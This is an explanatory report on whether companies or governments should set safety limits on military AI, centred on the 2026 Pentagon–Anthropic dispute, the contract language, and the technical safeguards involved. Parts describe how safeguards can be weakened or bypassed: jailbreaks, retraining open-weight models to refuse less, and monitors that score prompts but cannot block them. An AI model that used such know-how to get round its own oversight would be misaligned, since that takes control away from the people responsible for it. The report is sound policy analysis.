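# Who should set and enforce safety limits on military AI: companies or governments

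## Background: the limits, the actors and the 2026 dispute

A safety limit on military artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or technical barrier that keeps people from using an AI system in ways that whoever sets the limit considers too dangerous, unreliable or abusive. Written limits include statutes, orders inside a defense ministry, and usage policies, the parts of contracts where AI companies list what customers may not do with their models. Technical safeguards include training, filters, monitoring and access controls that restrict what a model will do. Governments and the companies that sell AI can both set limits, and they do not always want the same ones. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about two such limits, first in public and then in court.

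Most people call the department the Pentagon. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, so that name appears on many of the documents.

### What the limits apply to

The usual limit on AI targeting is that a human must make the decision. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives the example of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to generate very long lists of targets, which a human operator approves before any strike. Without the operator, they would be fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Asaro is uneasy even with the operator in place, because the software has already done most of the targeting, and requiring approval does not guarantee a careful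 check of the list.

The surveillance example comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do so for millions of people. A limit might forbid a government to do this to its own population, but drafting one is hard. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what "illegal surveillance of Americans" covers.

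A company can set a limit for one customer and relax it for another, as Anthropic has done with cyber operations. Its commercial usage policy is stricter than its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, issued in August, is the main ruling so far in the litigation over the dispute, and it sets out the facts that neither side contests.

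### Why the question arises now

Armies have long bought weapons from private firms without much argument over who decides how to use them. A defense ministry writes the specification for a tank, a manufacturer builds to it, and the finished tank does roughly one job. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies train them for the commercial market, and militaries then find uses for them. Military uses of Anthropic's model, Claude, have included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Washington Post reporters noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* that the uses of a gun or a jet engine stay fairly fixed, while those of AI keep changing. So neither buyer nor seller can list all of a model's uses in advance.

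Few companies can supply such a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to four of them (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), each with a ceiling of $200 million, as part of a "commercial-first approach" to AI. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that under arrangements like these the Pentagon buys access to AI it does not control, and a handful of unaccountable firms gain an effective veto over how the country uses it. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has more choice than that, because the leading models perform about equally well and the department already runs dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

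Critics of company limits often compare AI with older weapons. Sanders and Schneier observe that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guardrails. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions the plane could fly. This is a good argument against a supplier choosing missions, but a weaker one against a supplier warning what its product cannot safely do, since aircraft makers also give such warnings. Anthropic defended one of its two limits roughly as a warning of this kind.

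### Who could have the final say

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro (2026) asks whether the executive branch, private companies or Congress should set the guardrails for military AI. Courts and international bodies, which can set limits by treaty, are also candidates. Any of these might act as a guardian, meaning a body that has the final say over a safety limit and the duty to enforce it.

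One body often has the final say over a limit while another enforces it, so it helps to ask who writes a limit, who enforces it, and who answers for it if it fails. Anthropic wrote the usage policy that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude. But the policy was purely contractual, and the District Court found that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. If an officer had broken one of its limits, Anthropic might never have known. If Claude had then helped to pick the wrong target, the public would presumably have expected the Pentagon, not Anthropic, to answer for it.

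The Pentagon's own limits have a different weakness. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing before deployment, but the directive is internal policy, not statute, as Brianna Rosen of Oxford notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The department writes the rule, enforces it on itself and can change it. A legislature can bind the department from outside but relies on others to enforce its laws, and a court generally can't act until someone brings a case.

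### The dispute, from 2024 to March 2026

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic made it available through Palantir, a defense software contractor, on a platform cleared for material up to "secret". By public accounts, it was then the only large language model running inside classified systems. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed in July 2025. The District Court found that throughout this period the usage policy for military work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon did not regard those terms as a security risk.

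The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which became known as its red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language.

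On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with the help of Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved the company's model. Defense One (2026) reported that Michael called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon", because it showed how far the military might depend on one software provider, and that he worried Anthropic could shut off access during an operation. Anthropic denies that the question signaled disapproval. The District Court, which describes the episode without naming the raid, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. It also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic could, however, decline to supply the next model.

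Six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the Pentagon's negotiating position into policy for every vendor. In a memo of January 9, published by the Department of War (2026), he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a model without limits from the vendor, which would leave only the law and the Pentagon's internal rules as limits. Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute, including some of those internal rules. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model does what people intend.

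Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. By an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He said that unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a company's products from defense systems on security grounds. Alternatively, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, which it could use to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

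Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and gave a separate reason for each red line. He wrote that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He also argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His objection to autonomous weapons is a manufacturer's judgment of its own product, and it could stop applying as models improve. Amodei allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. His objection to surveillance is a political judgment, and a better model would only make the problem worse. A company has some special standing to judge its own product, but it is less obvious why it should have any to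 make the political judgment.

The Pentagon's stated reason for opposing the limits was that no company should be able to jeopardize critical operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" but had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. To support the Pentagon's position, officials described a meeting at which Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. They said Amodei answered that the military could call Anthropic and work it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defense. Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. If both sides were being candid, the Pentagon did not plan the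 disputed uses and Anthropic had never had to block them, so the dispute was mostly about who got to decide.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already relying on it. He wrote that the military's decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and not to a company's terms of service. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. By 10:12 p.m. Washington time, OpenAI had a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI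 Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, alongside safeguards that it says protect the same two red lines.

The formal designation is dated March 3, and the letter reached Anthropic the next day. It was narrower than Hegseth's post, barring Anthropic from procurements for national security systems but not affecting contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon justified it in a four-page memo by Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war and that the company had grown hostile in the press. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Amodei still denied seeking the power Hegseth described. He wrote on March 5 in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the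 military and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Anthropic sued on March 9, and in August the District Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully.

### Two claims about guardians

Many commentators on the dispute hold that the profit motive makes companies poor guardians. Sanders and Schneier call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". They argue that when rival models perform about equally, a reputation for ethics has market value, which may well be worth more to Anthropic than the contract it lost. An opinion piece in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot claim moral authority over the military while selling, as fast as it can, a technology that Amodei predicts will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Both arguments concern Anthropic's motives. In practice, it kept its two limits under threat of penalties that it later said could cut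 its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The reputation argument is hard to test on this case alone, because the pursuit of profit could explain either holding firm or giving in.

The other claim is that public institutions are too weak to guard the limits better than companies do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, welcomed the August ruling but complained in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress has "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy by statute and left people to depend on the whims of private companies. Rozenshtein likewise finds that Congress has required some reporting but set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue.

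Neither EFF nor Rozenshtein concludes that companies should keep the job of setting limits. Both want Congress to take it over, and so, it seems, does Amodei, the head of the company concerned. "I actually do believe it is Congress's job," he said of domestic surveillance in an interview that EFF quotes. The question is then whether a company's limits are worth having while Congress has none of its own.

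## Limits written into contracts

A company's usage policy binds the military only after a military buyer or supplier has agreed to it. How well the agreement works depends on whose interpretation of its terms prevails and what the company can do if the military breaks them.

### From usage policy to contract term

Anthropic loosens its usage restrictions for some governments through contracts. According to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), it may sign contracts that fit its restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. For example, it might let a carefully selected agency use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence while still forbidding domestic surveillance.

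Often the Pentagon is not the party that accepts the terms. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied Claude as a subcontractor of Palantir. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the usage policy for military work.

When the Pentagon negotiated directly with Anthropic over GenAI.mil, it proposed its own wording. Its drafts repeatedly qualified its commitments with "as appropriate", which would have let it decide when a limit applied. The Decoder, relaying The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon was not ready to delete the phrase until the last day of the talks. Shortly before the deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the latest compromise text came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to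 be disregarded at will". The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes emails in the court record in which Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable". Amodei objected that US law permits domestic surveillance, so "all lawful uses" would include it, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

The parties to a contract can keep amending it after they sign it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which version is in force. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which the Pentagon released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit. This version includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement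 does not include it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to the reporters that they had the signed version, then told them a few hours later to disregard that.

Once a contract is in force, the first person to interpret it is whoever wants to use the model, perhaps with advice from a Pentagon lawyer. The vendor's interpretation matters only if the vendor finds out about the use and objects.

### What a vendor can do about a breach

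Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that nobody can tell whether a red line is enforceable without knowing what kind of contract it is in. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that AI reaches the military in several ways, and the vendor's rights differ in each.

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, the government's main rulebook for contracts. It supplies standard clauses and a way to settle disputes, but it also lets the government order changes to a contract or end it at will, powers that no private customer has. A vendor that thinks the government has broken a term usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and if it wins, it usually gets money. That works tolerably well for a late payment, but with a safety limit, the vendor has to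 keep supplying the model to the people it accuses of misusing it. It is also unclear what sum a court would award, since the people under surveillance suffer the harm and the vendor may have lost nothing.

Other transaction agreements are flexible defense contracts outside the FAR, and the Pentagon uses them heavily for AI prototypes. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover them. The parties may copy its procedures into their agreement but do not have to, so the vendor has only the rights to dispute, suspend or terminate that it negotiated. This could suit a careful vendor better than a FAR contract, because it could bargain for a right to stop service on the day it discovers a breach, but a vendor could also end up with no effective remedy.

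Anthropic's July 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, and HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype award as one too. OpenAI did not disclose which type of agreement it signed for classified work in February 2026, but it is probably the same type, since The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats the February terms as an amendment to the 2025 deal. The public cannot easily check because, as Poulson notes, these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website.

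When a model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir, there are at least two contracts: one between the Pentagon and the integrator, and a separate commercial one between the integrator and the developer. If an officer breaks the developer's usage policy, the developer may have a claim against the integrator alone, which would then have to choose between a supplier and its largest kind of customer. Whether the Pentagon has any obligation depends on whether the integrator included the restriction in their contract. In a Pentagon document complaining that Anthropic had questioned a military operation, Michael wrote that the use was permitted under the terms of the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

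### Explicit prohibitions and references to law

Anthropic wanted the contract to explicitly forbid two uses, whether or not they were lawful, because it considered mass surveillance of Americans unacceptable even where the law allows it. The Pentagon would still be the first to interpret whether a use was forbidden, but a legal opinion that the use was lawful would not settle the question.

The contract text published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", then lists things the models will not do, nearly all of them defined by reference to existing law or Pentagon policy. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls explicit "all lawful use" language atypical in defense contracts and notes that Anthropic's original agreement had none.

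OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon says its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. If that policy does not require human control of some weapon, this clause does not forbid OpenAI's models from directing it. To rule that out, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, so that they do not run on the weapons themselves.

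The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says its contract accounts for this by referring to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, looser policy would not loosen the contract. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point to the opening words of the clause, which allow all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law". Neither those words nor the reference to "Department policy" includes a date. The published text does date one policy, the directive on autonomous weapons, to January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. Unpublished parts of the contract may tie it to the laws and policies of a fixed date. On the published words alone, the Pentagon could argue that "applicable" means applicable on the day of use.

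The February text on surveillance was weaker. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities were the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. Almost any project with a stated purpose is constrained in some way, and a lawyer could argue that information anyone can buy is not private. Astral Codex Ten found no provision in the contract that would prevent the kind of mass surveillance Amodei was worried about.

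After a public backlash, Altman approached the Pentagon and they agreed on new language, which OpenAI announced on March 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had not yet formally signed it. The main addition, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", is that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A further sentence records that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include this.

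Tillipman worries that the word "intentionally" makes the prohibition depend on how the Pentagon describes a project. Suppose an analyst is looking for a foreign spy network and the model returns detailed files on Americans who had contact with it. The analyst did not set out to watch Americans, and the contract as published does not define "domestic surveillance" to include results that were foreseeable but not sought. She thinks the qualifier may nullify the prohibition unless the parties add such a definition or a process for handling such results.

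"Consistent with applicable laws" may mean that the Pentagon must obey both the ban and the law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the listed laws already forbid, in which case the clause adds little. Tillipman leans toward the narrower reading because the rest of the agreement leaves interpretation to the government. A decent argument for the broader reading is that agencies can generally buy commercial data without a warrant, so the sentence about commercially acquired information would add little if the ban covered only what the law already forbids. That sentence also puts the Pentagon's own understanding on record, which would make a narrower reading awkward to adopt later. In a post quoted by Fortune, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the amendment "a significant improvement" on surveillance and added that it does not address autonomous weapons.

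The amended text is broader than Anthropic's red line in one respect. Anthropic objected to *mass* surveillance, but OpenAI's clause has no such threshold. Read literally, it would prohibit deliberate monitoring of even a single American.

### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Fortune reported that Michael said in March he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms", and OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. Only some of the terms the other companies signed are known, and those differ.

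xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had reportedly agreed to "any lawful use" by late February, according to *AI vs. the Pentagon*, and nobody has published any exceptions that it obtained.

*Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (TradingPedia, 2026) summarizes an April report in The Information on the terms of Google's agreement. Reuters could not verify the report. The reported terms let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but say that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create an obligation, and "should not" reads more like advice. The qualifier about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the agreement would permit mass surveillance under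 proper supervision. Google reportedly also agreed that it has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and that it will help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Oracle soon joined them. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives the permitted scope as "lawful operational use" and presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Google's reported wording suggests the terms vary. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites a person familiar with one unnamed company's agreement. That agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts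 autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, several of the companies have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Those statements are not contract terms, and the agreements themselves are not public.

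The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of the contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's amendment of February 27 has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. None of the released Google or xAI documents has such a section. Those companies' contracts for classified networks may have one, but the government had not yet handed them over when The Intercept published in September.

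The same papers show that the contracts also give vendors an advisory role. All four companies agreed to hold risk-forecasting exercises with the Pentagon and to comment on its AI strategy, which gives them regular chances to warn that a use is unsafe, but the Pentagon does not have to act on the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to relying on companies at all to report the risks of their own products, because they have a conflict of interest.

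### One request under both designs

Suppose a Pentagon analyst asks a model to combine purchased location records, social media posts and court files on several thousand US residents and write a profile of each. The parties argued over something close to this. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including location and browsing records.

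The Pentagon's legal purchase of the records does not exempt the analyst's request from Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon could still argue that several thousand people are not a "mass", or that compiling a file once is not "surveillance", and the court's description of the usage policy defines neither word. Anthropic cannot see the prompt, so the analyst decides at the time whether the request is allowed, perhaps after asking a lawyer. If Anthropic learned of the project later, perhaps from a journalist, it could allege a breach, against the integrator if one had supplied Claude, or otherwise through whatever procedure its own agreement provided. It could also decline to supply the next model.

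Under OpenAI's February text, Pentagon lawyers would ask whether the project was lawful, and they would probably conclude that it was. OpenAI disagreed about what its contract allowed, and its spokesperson said in a statement carried by TechYes that the system could not be used to analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". But the Pentagon makes the initial decision about what the contract allows, and it need not accept OpenAI's interpretation.

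The March amendment makes the request harder for the lawyers to approve. The location records are commercially acquired personal information, and writing thousands of profiles looks like deliberate monitoring. The amendment bans deliberate monitoring whatever the source of the data, so the ban would apply even if the posts and court files were free. To approve the request, the lawyers would have to say that the residents were not its target. OpenAI might notice the request, since it says it can monitor use of its models. Its remedy would be to terminate the contract.

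Google's reported wording might be satisfied if the analyst, a human, reviewed the profiles.

Anthropic's prohibition and OpenAI's amended clause therefore lead to roughly the same answer for this request, but they differ in how the Pentagon could get around it. Against Anthropic, it would have to argue about the ordinary meaning of "mass surveillance", while against OpenAI it could also argue about law and intention, which it knows more about and in practice rules on first. Neither contract gives the vendor a way to intervene before the analyst has the profiles.

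### Why ending the contract comes too late

OpenAI says it could terminate if the government violates the terms, "as with any contract". Termination means withdrawing the model, which the vendor can do only after it discovers the breach. The government would still have any profiles an analyst has already made with the model, and termination can't undo a strike already carried out on a model's recommendation.

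The vendor may also be unable to withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A vendor that does terminate its contract loses its say over the project, which the Pentagon can continue with another supplier.

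The threat of termination could still deter a breach if losing the model would hurt the department. That seems plausible when the department depends on one vendor, but less so as it adds vendors, which the Pentagon has been doing. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that GenAI.mil offered three companies' chatbots by the end of August.

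### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it cannot replace public law. A statute goes through public debate and binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it, while a contract binds only its two parties, who may negotiate it in secret and amend it when they like. OpenAI and the Pentagon settled their first classified terms in a few days. They revised the rules on surveillance of Americans after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, and the public learned of the change from Altman's social media posts. Tillipman objects that no formal legal or governance review produced the new wording and that a change of mood could as easily remove it, though she doesn't claim the wording was worse.

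She also points out that the administration is cutting back the FAR. With fewer default rules, more depends on what each vendor negotiates, and the customer has already announced that it wants no limits beyond the law. In January Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Supporters of contract limits reply that nothing better is available yet. Until Congress closes the gap in surveillance law that Amodei complained about, a vendor can at least refuse to sell its models without a restriction. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on language about purchased personal data three days after their first deal, and Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

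This is a good reason to want such clauses, and Tillipman's argument does not really contradict it. She accepts that the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes apply to the government with or without a contract. But she denies that a clause settles the questions those laws leave open when the government interprets it and the vendor can enforce it only after the fact. The clauses may still do some good, because an officer who wants to object to a project can point to a written prohibition, and a reporter who uncovers the project can call it a breach instead of merely a controversial use. Both effects are stronger when the prohibition is explicit and the text is public, but so far the public has seen only the excerpts that companies chose to publish, the redacted pages released to The Intercept and some leaked phrases.

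Vendors may also have less room for such clauses outside the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a contract term that would require vendors to permit any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar AI systems from refusing an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

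## Limits built into the model and the service

Technical safeguards act while someone is using the model, so they can intervene before an analyst has the output, which none of the contracts lets a vendor do. Companies' five main safeguards are training the model to refuse, filters that score or block requests, monitoring, keeping the model on the company's own cloud, and putting cleared staff on the project. How much protection each one gives on a classified network depends largely on who controls it there.

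### Training a model to refuse

During training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests, and the tendency to decline becomes part of the model. Appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic does this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a September ruling for the government in a parallel case under a different statute. Anthropic has blocked Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described it as a set of principles that include balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

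Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so they work even on a network with no connection to the company. The customer has no setting to turn them off, but anyone who holds a model's parameters can retrain it to refuse less. The Pentagon could do this with the open-weight models it also runs.

Training a model to refuse requests works best when the request itself is plainly harmful, and poorly when the harm lies in the purpose or scale. A request to summarize one person's movements looks the same whether the analyst is investigating one suspect or working through a list of ten thousand residents, and the model may receive only one name at a time.

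Users also find ways around trained refusals and filters, called jailbreaks. In June 2026, US officials believed that someone had found one for Fable 5, a commercial Anthropic model. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said that officials had not identified specific concerns. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to accept fewer restrictions.

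### Filters and monitoring

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores each request or answer and can block it. The company can change a filter without retraining the model. Commercial Claude has filters that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. They don't always refuse openly. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a backlash over Fable 5, which downgrades some requests and rejects others. Anthropic said this was partly for national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their chips.

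Monitoring means keeping records of use and looking for patterns across them. It can catch a project made up of many requests that each look harmless. It usually comes too late to prevent the first misuse, and it requires access to the records.

Where Anthropic has that access, it has found misuse. In a September 2026 report, the company described suspected Chinese government-linked operators who had used Claude to surveil Uyghurs in Xinjiang and religious communities elsewhere, KEYT reported. Anthropic said it had also disrupted attempts to use its models to develop drones and missiles. These cases are fairly close to the uses that Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out. The report can include only the cases that Anthropic noticed.

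### What remains in Claude Gov

Claude Gov, the national security version, has some of the same protections, but they are weaker. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described them in its August 2026 order. The court based its findings on sworn declarations by Anthropic staff. The government did not rebut the declarations, so the court treated the findings as undisputed without a trial.

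Anthropic trains both Claude Gov and its commercial model to behave safely, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described Claude Gov as a version that "refuses less" when handling sensitive or classified queries. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block a prompt or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an analyst used Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans, the monitor might record a high score for every request, and Anthropic would not know.

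Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, so it cannot see the prompts, change the model, or switch it off afterwards. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. Before approving a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

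Beyond whatever the training happened to prevent, then, only the usage policy stood in the way of the two forbidden uses.

These facts undercut the government's main justification for excluding Anthropic. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

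The same evidence weakens the case for relying on Anthropic to enforce its red lines, because a company that cannot interfere with a missile defense operation cannot interfere with mass surveillance either.

### OpenAI's cloud and its staff

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its agreement in February. The Pentagon would reach its models only through the cloud, behind a "safety stack", OpenAI's term for the safeguards around a model. OpenAI would run the stack, including classifiers it could update, and would keep "full discretion" over it. The company said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Its red lines are the two it shares with Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

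If the system works as described, OpenAI can score requests, read the scores, and tighten a filter on the day it spots a problem, none of which Anthropic could do. OpenAI also complained that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's findings about Claude Gov largely support that complaint.

But this kind of control is close to what Michael's memo said the Pentagon could not tolerate from Anthropic. A vendor that runs and updates filters on a live service is in a much better position to do that than a vendor whose model sits unchanged on someone else's servers. Perhaps the Pentagon simply trusted OpenAI more. Or perhaps OpenAI's control is weaker in practice than its announcement suggests, and there are some reasons to suspect so:

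- The announcement described a plan. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported Altman as saying that OpenAI *will* build technical safeguards, and noted that the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.
- The section of the contract headed "System Oversight", which might explain who can block what, is the one the government blacked out.
- Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift all guardrails for government users in unclassified settings. OpenAI's later statement that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" concerned national security work, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but they sit badly together.

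Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. This was the opinion of a rival who had just lost the business, and OpenAI had barely begun to deploy the system.

OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud to keep them off weapons. This makes them hard to use in a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. The restriction matters less when the link works, since a model on a distant server could pick targets and send them to a weapon. The model could also do most of the choosing while a person approves its list. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any AI that contributes to decisions on lethal force, including systems that only advise commanders. OpenAI's models could fall into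 that broader category even if they run only in the cloud.

Keeping a model in the cloud does not hinder surveillance, because an analyst can combine purchased records on a remote server as easily as on a local one. OpenAI seems to accept this. When it explains why the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance, it cites the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its own staff, but not cloud deployment.

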